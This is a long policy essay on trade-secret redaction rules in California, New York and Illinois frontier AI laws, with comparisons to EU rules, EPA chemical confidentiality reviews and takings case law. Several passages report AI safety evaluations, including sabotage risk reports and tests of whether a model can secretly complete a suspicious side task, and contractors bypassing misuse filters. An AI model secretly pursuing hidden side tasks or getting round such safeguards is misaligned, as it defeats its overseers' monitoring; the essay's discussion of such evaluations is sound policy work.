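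California officials must consider trade secrets when they pass information on. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. When Cal OES or the Attorney General forwards an incident report elsewhere in government, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets. The statute gives them no definition to apply and no procedure for hearing the developer. New York's office may consider the same risks "at its discretion". It can forward summaries of internal use as well as incident reports, while California's forwarding provision doesn't mention those summaries.

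New York's exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It protects reports of risk from internal use sent "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A judge would probably still apply the exemption to these reports, as legislators evidently intended, because the same act requires a confidential channel for them. A newspaper could still argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

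### Illinois's auditor

Illinois is the only one of the three states that gives an outsider a right to read what a developer has blacked out. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of all the documents it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose a duty of confidence. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

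The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the redaction rules, so it could write that a redacted test result was not a trade secret. But it can't order the developer to restore the result. The developer also publishes the audit report "with appropriate redactions", so the developer might redact the criticism too.

State officials who ask for the audit report also receive it with redactions. But the act exempts "any unredacted version" that officials possess from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes.

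Illinois's audit provision lets developers impose security measures on the auditor to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", while its redaction clause mentions only trade secrets. A court could infer that Illinois legislators deliberately left ordinary confidential business information out of the redaction clause. This reading also has some weight in California because the three states' redaction clauses are almost identical, although a later Illinois law can't show what California legislators meant.

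### What the European regulator sees

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without redactions, except where national security laws require redactions. They publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. A European official might therefore read a full account of the failed safeguard while the European public learns less about it than Californians would.

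European incident reports are also much more detailed. According to Kodama and Chen, they must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrective measures taken or recommended. Signatories must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code obtains these details by having signatories report them in confidence. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must demonstrate its compliance with the AI Act by other means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

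Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep such material confidential. It protects business information whether or not it is a trade secret, but this protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Gauci thinks the article favours companies in practice, because regulators may demand only what is "strictly necessary", which the Act doesn't define, while a company can resist by claiming confidentiality with very little evidence. He would give companies 30 days to substantiate a claim, after which the material would automatically go to the regulator in a secure facility.

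His worry seems more serious for companies that make ordinary AI systems than for the Code's signatories, which have already agreed to hand over their full reports. His evidence of companies refusing supervisors comes from credit scoring, and the Commission was not due to start enforcing the Code until August 2026. But the time limit is a sensible precaution, because a four-month argument over a model report could last until nobody needs to read the report anymore.

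### Hattingh's criticisms and the enacted laws

In September 2025 Hattingh argued that four bills, from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, would let developers redact trade secrets even when the public needs that information to understand a catastrophic risk. He also argued that the bills had no procedure for checking whether a redacted passage really was a trade secret. Companies would therefore be able to withhold material for less legitimate reasons whenever they could argue that it was a trade secret, and evidence from other industries suggests that some would.

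Both criticisms apply to the laws as enacted. None of the three has an exception for safety information, and none sets out how an official can challenge a redaction. Hattingh described the drafts as allowing developers to redact whatever they "consider necessary", but that overstates what the enacted clauses allow, which is only redactions that "are necessary". The developer decides first under either wording, but under the enacted one its honest belief is not enough, and a court could find that it was wrong.

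The laws became weaker on access by officials after Hattingh wrote. He reported that officials could ask to see the unredacted text under every bill except California's. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, which required a developer to keep an unredacted protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed changes she had negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article with text very close to California's, shortened the retention period to five years, and gives officials no right to see what a developer has redacted.

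New York could restore that right without a new statute. The amended act authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules, including rules on "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". A rule could require developers to send these frameworks unredacted.

Illinois also moved away from publication. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill introduced that February, would have required developers to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. The law Illinois enacted instead has developers send the state a confidential summary each quarter. They must publish summaries of their assessments only when they release a new or substantially changed model, so the public may never see an assessment of a model that is not released.

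Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge trade-secret claims. The act improved on this point with rules on auditors' financial independence and technical competence, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and nothing requires the auditor to know trade-secret law.

### An exception and a review

Hattingh proposed adding a public-interest exception that would bar developers from redacting a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the developers' protocols for managing them. Hattingh also proposed that legislators list specific items, for example by stating that model weights always stay secret.

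His other proposal was a review in four steps:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to give the public the information.
4. The developer releases the revised document.

Legislators could make review of companies' secrecy claims optional or compulsory, decide who bears the burden of proof, or assign the review to an independent body. Federal law on hazardous chemicals and several state rules on fracking already allow officials to challenge such claims, and the federal law also allows members of the public to petition for a challenge.

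The failed safeguard shows how the two would work together. Suppose a developer publishes its assessment with both test scores and the description of the training blacked out. At the third step, it could offer to publish the scores and say that four months of refusal training had made almost no difference, without revealing how the training was done. The public would learn that the safeguard doesn't work, and rivals would gain very little.

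Hattingh considers the exception the more important proposal, partly because it would warn companies early not to expect absolute secrecy, which could matter if they later challenged a disclosure law in court. But he concedes that without a review the exception might make little difference to what companies redact.

For evaluation results, the review would probably achieve more than the exception. Most scores, ratings and bare incident facts are weak candidates for trade-secret protection, so an official applying the ordinary definition could have them restored without an exception. The exception is needed for the smaller group of findings that are trade secrets but that the public needs, such as the failed safeguard or a new test that a rival could copy from a one-line description.

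Neither proposal stops a developer from leaving a fact out of its summary. An exception that forbids redaction applies only to facts the developer has included, and Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. The exception could even encourage vaguer documents, because a developer that writes less has less to defend. To prevent this, legislators would have to list what a summary must contain. A list would also avoid the uncertainty that Keller and Aplin expect from broad carve-outs, which a phrase like "reasonably inform" could create too.

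### The case for the laws as written

Legislators had respectable reasons for protecting trade secrets. AI companies have very valuable ones, as Hattingh agrees, and some would be dangerous in the wrong hands. According to SB 53's findings, major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. A law that also demanded their trade secrets might have led cooperative companies to oppose it.

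It might also have led to lawsuits. Colorado's broader AI law of 2024 faced suits from xAI and the Justice Department, and the state rewrote it in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned in March 2026 that rules not calibrated to risk "may invite legal challenge". A redaction clause that resembles existing trade-secret law gives a company much less to sue about. The public loses some information through redactions, but it would lose more if a court blocked the entire law.

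Defenders can add that officials also provide a check, alongside the public. Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Martinez reads the redaction clause as not covering these confidential filings, which would mean that a developer can't black out passages in them.

Employees can also go to the authorities. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop staff responsible for critical safety risks from telling the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the act. This ban has no exception for trade secrets. Kodama and Chen note that a broader California statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so an engineer who knew a redaction was unjustified could presumably report that too. Illinois has similar protections for safety staff, but New York's amended act has none of its own.

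This defence is strongest for internal use and weakest for public redactions. In California, developers send Cal OES different documents from the ones they redact for the public. If a developer removes the failed safeguard from a transparency report, Cal OES doesn't receive the result unless it also appears in a summary of risk from internal use. The developer writes those summaries, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to ask for the assessment behind them. Officials can see much of the material only where the full report goes to them, as in Europe.

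Letting officials read the unredacted text in confidence would solve most of this problem at little commercial cost, so the need to protect real secrets doesn't explain why officials can't ask for it. New York's legislators could have kept officials' right to request the text and still protected every trade secret from competitors.

### The attempt to override state laws

Congress had not replaced any of these laws by early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Neither is a statute, and neither had changed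 what the three frontier laws require developers to publish.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

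A state that adopted Hattingh's exception would probably violate the original bill's ban on new state requirements, because requiring companies to disclose what the law currently lets them redact looks like a new obligation.

Trahan's later proposal to let stronger state laws stand was only an outline in late November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so the revised version may have a better chance of passing than the original.

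Under the revised approach, somebody would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A state law that required a developer to publish the failed safeguard would protect the public better, but unless Congress specifies whose protection it means, the developer could argue in court that the law is less protective of trade secrets.

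## Do companies claim confidentiality too broadly?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers make the initial decision about what to redact, and none sets out a procedure for checking it. Developers therefore have reason to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret even when the claim is weak.

To claim confidentiality, a developer only has to mark a passage and write a sentence of explanation. If nobody challenges the claim, it keeps the passage from customers, journalists and people who might sue, as well as from competitors, so the developer benefits even if no competitor would have wanted the information. Challenges are likely to be rare, because outsiders can't see what they would be challenging. Hattingh adds that often only a court settles whether something is a trade secret, and until then companies have an incentive to treat anything arguable as if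 it qualified.

Contracts also give developers a reason to redact too much. Martinez notes that developers use information licensed from other companies under non-disclosure agreements, so a developer that redacts too little may breach a contract, while one that redacts too much may face a penalty from the state. The first risk is probably greater in practice, because a licensor can recognise its own information in a published report, but the Attorney General can't tell from a redacted passage whether the redaction was necessary.

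### The arithmetic of a weak claim

Take the earlier example of a developer whose staff review only 5% of the changes its model makes to training code, a figure that makes for a weak trade-secret claim. Assume, with invented numbers, that:

- publishing the figure would cost the developer $2 million in lost customers and legal trouble;
- redacting it costs $5,000 in lawyers' time;
- the Attorney General challenges 2% of redactions and wins half of the challenges;
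- a developer that loses pays SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and $500,000 in legal fees, and then has to publish the figure anyway.

The chance of losing is 1%, and losing costs $3.5 million. The expected cost of redacting is therefore $5,000 + 0.01 × $3.5 million, or $40,000, against $2 million for publishing. More frequent challenges change the result less than one might expect:

| Share of redactions challenged | Chance of losing | Expected cost of redacting |
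|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | $40,000 |
| 25% | 12.5% | $442,500 |
| 100% | 50% | $1,755,000 |

Even if the Attorney General challenged every redaction, redacting would still be cheaper than publishing, because the developer would win half the time. Publishing would be cheaper only if the developer's chance of losing exceeded 57%. If the Attorney General challenged only a quarter of redactions, the penalty and fees together would have to reach about $14 million before publishing became cheaper.

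The incentive to redact a fact also grows with what its publication would cost the developer. At the 2% rate, the developer would not redact a fact if publishing it would cost less than about $20,000. It gains most from making weak confidentiality claims over the facts that customers and lawmakers would react to most strongly.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that an employee or evaluator might reveal what the developer hid. People would then trust the developer's later reports less, and that loss of trust could outweigh all the other drawbacks of hiding the information.

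### Secrets that no competitor wants

Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, collect cases in which companies and governments used secrecy claims to protect something other than a competitive advantage. They argue that trade-secret law is turning into a law of "seclusion", a general right to conceal information from everybody. In their view, companies too often treat their wish to avoid embarrassment as an intellectual property right.

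The paper's opening example is the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in 2020 to lend money to businesses during the pandemic. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to name the borrowers and called the information proprietary. The companies argued that competitors might work out employees' salaries from the loans and hire the workers away. News organisations sued, and within days the government agreed to release information on loans above $150,000.

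An AI developer could make a similar argument about the 5% figure, for example that a rival might use it to recruit unhappy safety staff. Almost any fact that makes a company look bad could conceivably help a competitor, so a court needs to ask how large the advantage would be.

Graves and Katyal sort their cases by the public concern involved:

- *Investigation.* Journalists, campaigners or whistleblowers want the information. In one case a company sued a whistleblower for stealing trade secrets after he or she had kept files to report a possible breach of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate accounting.
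- *Delegation.* A government relies on private software to make decisions about public benefits or to produce evidence for a prosecution, then refuses to show the source code to the people affected.
- *Dignity.* Employers treat facts about their workers as confidential, including diversity statistics and totals of workplace injuries that they have already reported to the Department of Labor.

These cases support two different complaints. Some of the information, such as injury totals, does not meet the definition of a trade secret. Other information, such as source code, may well meet it, but Graves and Katyal think the public's need for that information is too great to ignore. Only claims over the first kind of information are too broad under existing law. A developer withholds information from the public by redacting either its hacking prompt or the 5% figure, but it misuses the definition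 only when it redacts the figure.

The article can't show how common either kind is. The many disputes it describes were chosen because they are unusual, and claims that no one contests don't become public. It also acknowledges that recent, detailed data on the growth of trade-secret litigation are hard to find.

Critics of broad confidentiality claims want judges to give companies less benefit of the doubt. Judges could ask for proof that the information would be valuable to competitors, question claims that a collection of ordinary facts is a secret compilation, and require the company to identify the secret specifically. That last requirement is needed for AI companies too, since xAI described its secrets only in general terms when it challenged a California disclosure law.

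### What happened when regulators checked

The best figures on excessive confidentiality claims come from the chemical industry. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets companies mark information in their EPA filings as confidential, and for decades the agency seldom checked whether those claims were justified.

Companies must notify the EPA before making a new chemical. According to a report summarised by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70% of these notices from 1979 to 1982, and in 92% by 1990. EDF calls this a "learning curve", in which companies made more claims as they learned that they faced little or no consequence, even for claims that the law or EPA rules clearly ruled out.

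The trend alone doesn't prove that the extra claims were wrong, because a company launching a new chemical often has a real reason to hide the chemical's identity from rivals. EDF also campaigns for disclosure. But competitive worries can't explain claims over information that the rules already barred companies from claiming as confidential.

In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had the authority to evaluate confidentiality claims but said it lacked the resources to challenge many of them. State environmental agencies wanted some of the withheld information to warn emergency crews about highly toxic substances at factories. In 2010 the EPA announced that, with limited exceptions, it would reject claims that hid a chemical's identity in a health and safety study. It also began reviewing more than 16,000 confidential chemical identities and asked the industry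 to make fewer claims.

Congress went further in June 2016, when it amended the Act to make companies defend their claims and the EPA check them. According to EDF's (2020) comments to the EPA, a company must now justify most claims when it makes them, instead of waiting to be asked. Once a chemical is on the market, the EPA must review any claim to hide its specific identity, unless the claim is exempt. It must also review a representative sample of at least 25% of other claims. It has 90 days for each review. Many claims also expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

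EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* (the initials stand for the Act and for confidential business information) gives the results for cases received between June 22, 2016 and April 1, 2025:

| Final decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA approved every claim it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| EPA approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| EPA denied every claim it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
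| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

In 39% of the cases it decided, the EPA rejected at least part of what the company wanted to keep confidential. In another 573 cases, the companies withdrew all their claims before a decision. These companies knew that they would have to justify their claims and that an official might read the justification, so the share of bad claims was probably higher when companies didn't have to justify them and no official would check.

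The 39% figure means that if a regulator had accepted every claim, it would have wrongly hidden a lot of information, at least by its own standards. The figure doesn't measure dishonesty, because a company can lose a claim by filling in a form badly or explaining a real secret poorly, and the published totals don't separate those cases from claims that never had any merit. It also doesn't transfer to AI developers, who make far fewer claims about very different information.

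Reviews under the reform have also been slow. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund wrote that the EPA presented its first decisions three and a half years after Congress had required them. The EPA extended its deadline for reviewing the confidential identities of chemicals already in commerce by two years, to February 2026. Because of computer problems in 2024, it sent out final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals. It also listed 17,364 cases as still under review, but the totals on the same page don't add up, so the size of the backlog is unclear. A review of AI redactions that took three and a half years would be almost useless, because the developer would have replaced the model long before it ended.

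### Promises of silence

A developer can also keep findings private by contract, without claiming that anything is a trade secret. In the best-known example, the news site Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

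A ban on criticism protects a company's reputation, so it belongs with the cases that Graves and Katyal describe. It could cover an opinion about safety that contained no confidential information. SB 53 has since barred companies from gagging safety staff who report to the authorities, but it doesn't protect what staff tell the public.

Outside testers work under similar restrictions. Martinez cites OpenAI's 2023 statement that members of its Red Teaming Network, outside experts who look for flaws in its models, would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements can protect genuine secrets, since testers may see unreleased models.

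METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) illustrates how much confidentiality can cover in practice. It sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. These rules are sensible for an organisation that depends on companies' willingness to share, but they also cover facts about a company that no court would call a trade secret.

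### Redactions in AI safety documents

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI developers claim confidentiality without good grounds. A proper study would require reading several companies' unredacted documents and testing each hidden passage against the legal definition, as the EPA does with confidentiality claims about chemicals. The evidence so far is public documents with visible gaps and a few outside reviews, mostly of one company.

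Companies can avoid the need for redactions by writing vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an action such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", which gives readers little to check.

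The study assessed commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is hiding anything. The company may not have decided what to do. But a company that adopted the best published practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. For each of those practices, at least one company was willing to let competitors read about it, which weakens any argument that the others kept quiet to protect trade secrets.

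In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal "commercially sensitive or proprietary information" to a degree that the public benefit didn't justify. This standard is broader than SB 53's because it covers commercially sensitive information that might not be a trade secret, but it is also narrower because it weighs the public benefit, which SB 53's redaction clause doesn't require. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as redacted, so readers can't tell what it was about, which makes the redaction hard to judge.

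METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave METR its report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the difference. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

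The hidden passages were relatively small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR thought that competitors could plausibly benefit from these details and that the redactions were justified on balance. But it asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In response, Anthropic added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The estimate stayed private, with METR's agreement.

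Five months later METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6, four of which Anthropic had marked as protecting intellectual property. One of the four contained no intellectual property, although METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had marked the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

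The wrong label did no legal harm, because METR judged the redactions by whether they were reasonable. A developer that made the same mistake in a document required by SB 53 might have no right to withhold the passage, because commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify a redaction under that law. But METR found only one doubtful label in five, at a company that had invited the inspection, and it was not applying the statutory definition.

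METR's approval also covers only visible redactions. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the information it had shared privately. Some of that information would have been useful to readers but not to rivals. For example, Anthropic told METR that its tests of how well Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported.

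The staff survey behind Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research had a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of them had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic and expected the company to correct the report. In both cases the public found out because METR could ask questions and publish the answers. Challenging redactions would not have revealed either fact, since Anthropic had not redacted anything there.

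An evaluator in METR's position isn't fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed the survey review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and had no right to approve the final text. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and could redact whatever it liked from that information. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions partly because it needs good relationships with the companies.

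The companies' redactions may look more reasonable in METR's reports than they would to a judge or a regulator. METR has not approved everything, however. In its review of the staff survey, it found the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate to establish the "very low" rating, though it agreed with the rating on other grounds. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more demanding arrangement, in which evaluators working inside a company would receive any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse, and would state publicly whether a redaction was material to their conclusions.

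### The bad news they published

Developers also publish much that the incentive argument predicts they would hide. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the clearest case. thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company volunteered a lot of information new to outsiders, including things he found alarming.

Some of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models when it wrote its February report. It later raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw, open for several weeks, to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Competitors would gain almost nothing from this information,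 so Anthropic would have had a weak trade-secret claim, but no one could easily have forced it to disclose the information.

Other disclosures were useful to competitors. Anthropic described a model that it planned to use only internally and reported that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. It published the score even though few test results would be easier to defend as a trade secret on their own.

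Anthropic may have gained from admitting its mistakes. thezvi was sceptical of the reports but ended up trusting the company slightly more, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit them all. The invented calculation assumed that a company can only lose money by publishing bad news. If readers assume that a silent company is hiding something worse, publishing can cost it less than staying silent.

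But thezvi's opinion improved only on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers can't check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote.

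## If a finding does qualify, can it still be disclosed?

A trade secret does not always have to stay secret. SB 53 lets a developer redact the failed-safeguard finding, a test result showing that refusal training hardly worked, if it qualifies as a trade secret. But that permission comes from SB 53 itself, and California's legislators could withdraw it. Ordinary trade-secret law probably wouldn't stop them, because it gives owners a claim against people who steal or leak secrets, and the federal statute does not prohibit lawful government activity. When the drug industry's trade association argued that the federal statute overrode an Oregon law on drug prices, the trial judge ruled for Oregon on that point.

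The larger obstacle is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government, including the states, from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is property, and it ceases to exist once everyone knows it, so a company can argue that a law requiring publication takes its property. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), commenting on the Oregon case, argues that mandatory disclosure can violate the amendment for this reason.

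The amendment requires payment for a taking but doesn't forbid it. In its leading case on trade secrets, the Supreme Court refused to block publication because the company could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. Having to pay can still deter a legislature. If a court valued a developer's training method at $500 million, a state would have to pay that much to publish it.

### Pesticide data and three sets of promises

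*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the strongest authority for treating safety findings as trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides, which federal law required before they could be sold. The Supreme Court held that such data were property under the Fifth Amendment to the extent that state law protected them as trade secrets. *Monsanto* remains the Court's only decision on an alleged taking of trade secrets, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

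Monsanto still lost most of the case. When the government physically seizes property, it must always pay. When a regulation only reduces what property is worth, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 dispute over building above a New York railway station. They ask how far the regulation upsets the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, how much value it destroys, and what kind of government action it is. In Monsanto's case the first factor decided the outcome, and the answer depended on what the law had promised when the company filed its data:

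| When Monsanto filed | What the pesticide statute provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No. Without an express promise, a company in an industry of great public concern had to expect that the government might decide to publish |
| 1972 to 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not publish what they had marked | Yes. Publication would break an explicit assurance |
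| After 1978 | The EPA could publish all health, safety and environmental data, even trade secrets | No. Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to file in return for permission to sell |

The same studies could therefore be property in all three periods, but the government would owe compensation only for publishing those from the second period. A developer that cites *Monsanto* to argue that its test results are property also has to accept the Court's view that a legislature can make publication a condition of selling a product.

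The decision also gives only limited support to the claim that safety findings are trade secrets. The government had agreed that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets under the 1939 Restatement's definition, so the Court didn't have to test individual results against that definition. An AI developer could not count on the same concession. Much of the data's commercial value also came from the registration system, which has no counterpart in the frontier AI laws.

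The Supreme Court also explained in a footnote that only a loss of advantage over competitors counts as the taking of a trade secret, for example if rivals use the published data to improve their own technology. If the data reveal a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall because customers value the product less, the company has lost money, but its trade secret has not been taken. The bakery's mice and its mouldy dough differ in the same way.

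Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the failed safeguard costs a developer $2 million in lost customers and $300,000 because rivals avoid the same mistake. Under the footnote, the developer could claim compensation for at most the $300,000. For a bare score or a rating of "low", the loss from helping rivals might be close to zero.

### Cigarettes and drug prices

Later cases have depended largely on how much secrecy a company could reasonably expect. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the case that Kapczynski criticises, cigarette companies convinced the federal appeals court in Boston that they could expect a great deal. They had guarded the recipes of individual brands for decades, and Massachusetts had traditionally protected such secrets. Massachusetts argued that the companies, like Monsanto after 1978, had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell there. The lead opinion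 rejected this argument on the ground that permission to keep selling a lawful product is not a benefit the state can exchange for a trade secret.

That court has since been less generous to companies in regulated industries. The controlling opinion in a 2005 case held that pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that administer drug insurance, should have expected possible disclosure because healthcare is so heavily regulated. A 2012 decision took a similar view of a health benefits trust. *Reilly* also concerned a list of ingredients, which a rival could have used to imitate a cigarette, so it better supports a developer defending its training technique than one defending a test score.

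The Oregon case involved a 2018 law that requires drug manufacturers to explain to the state any price increase of 10% or more in a year for a drug that costs at least $100 a month. Officials post the reports online but leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and the industry association, PhRMA, put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had never published any of the claimed secrets. PhRMA nevertheless asked the courts to declare that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking unless the state paid at the same time.

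A trial judge agreed, but in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision. It reasoned that manufacturers could not always expect secrecy, partly because governments have regulated drugs for more than a century. Oregon's trade-secret statute had also allowed disclosure in the public interest since the state adopted it in 1987, so manufacturers had never had an absolute right to secrecy there. Finally, the court reasoned that the challenged law resembled the rules in the third period in *Monsanto*, because companies knew the terms and could choose not to sell in Oregon.

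PhRMA objected that this choice was an illusion, and *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gave it some support. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that could justify making growers hand over 47% of their crop. The Ninth Circuit judges thought drugs were closer to pesticides than to raisins. They noted that the Supreme Court in *Horne* had distinguished raisins from hazardous products whose sellers must disclose safety information.

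The judges wrote that expectations of confidentiality "may be particularly diminished" for health and safety information, because governments have long required companies to disclose it. The case was about drug prices, so its outcome did not depend on this remark. But a state defending a law requiring AI companies to publish dangerous test results would quote it.

PhRMA also made its task harder by attacking the exception as a whole, because it had to show that no disclosure under the exception could be lawful. A company defending one secret would not have to show that. The judges accepted that publishing one figure might destroy a secret completely, although a company might keep most of the value of a compilation if officials published only part of it. The finding about the failed safeguard could be like the single figure, because one sentence conveys most of its value. The developer might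 well win on economic loss and then have to argue about expectations.

AI developers could fairly object to the Ninth Circuit's first reason that their industry is not yet highly regulated. SB 53 dates only from 2025, whereas Congress passed a drug labelling law in 1906. The second reason is weaker in California, where the closest equivalent to Oregon's exception is probably the rule in the Waymo case that a company can't use its trade-secret privilege to conceal fraud or work injustice. The third reason depends on a sale, so, like Kapczynski's rule, it doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

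### The petition to the Supreme Court

PhRMA took the case to the Supreme Court in petition 25-1018, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, named after Oregon's current official. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the property question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. The petition also raises a free-speech question.

As far as the published record shows, the Court has neither accepted nor rejected the petition. Oregon at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response on March 30, 2026. On June 22, the Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Georgetown Law's case tracker, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, still appeared to describe the petition as pending in September.

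At least one AI company thinks the outcome of the Supreme Court case *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) matters to it. The docket shows that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed its own brief on March 26, three weeks after losing the first round of its case against California.

The appeals judges held that regulated companies should expect less secrecy, and that PhRMA had not shown a taking in every case. PhRMA overstates this in its question, treating it as a holding that such companies categorically lack reasonable expectations. If the justices rejected the argument about regulated industries, Oregon could still rely on the age of its exception. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues about free speech, joined them on the property claim only because of the exception's age. A broad ruling for PhRMA would help AI developers much more, since it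 could make any state think carefully before publishing a trade secret that a company had to report.

### xAI's training data

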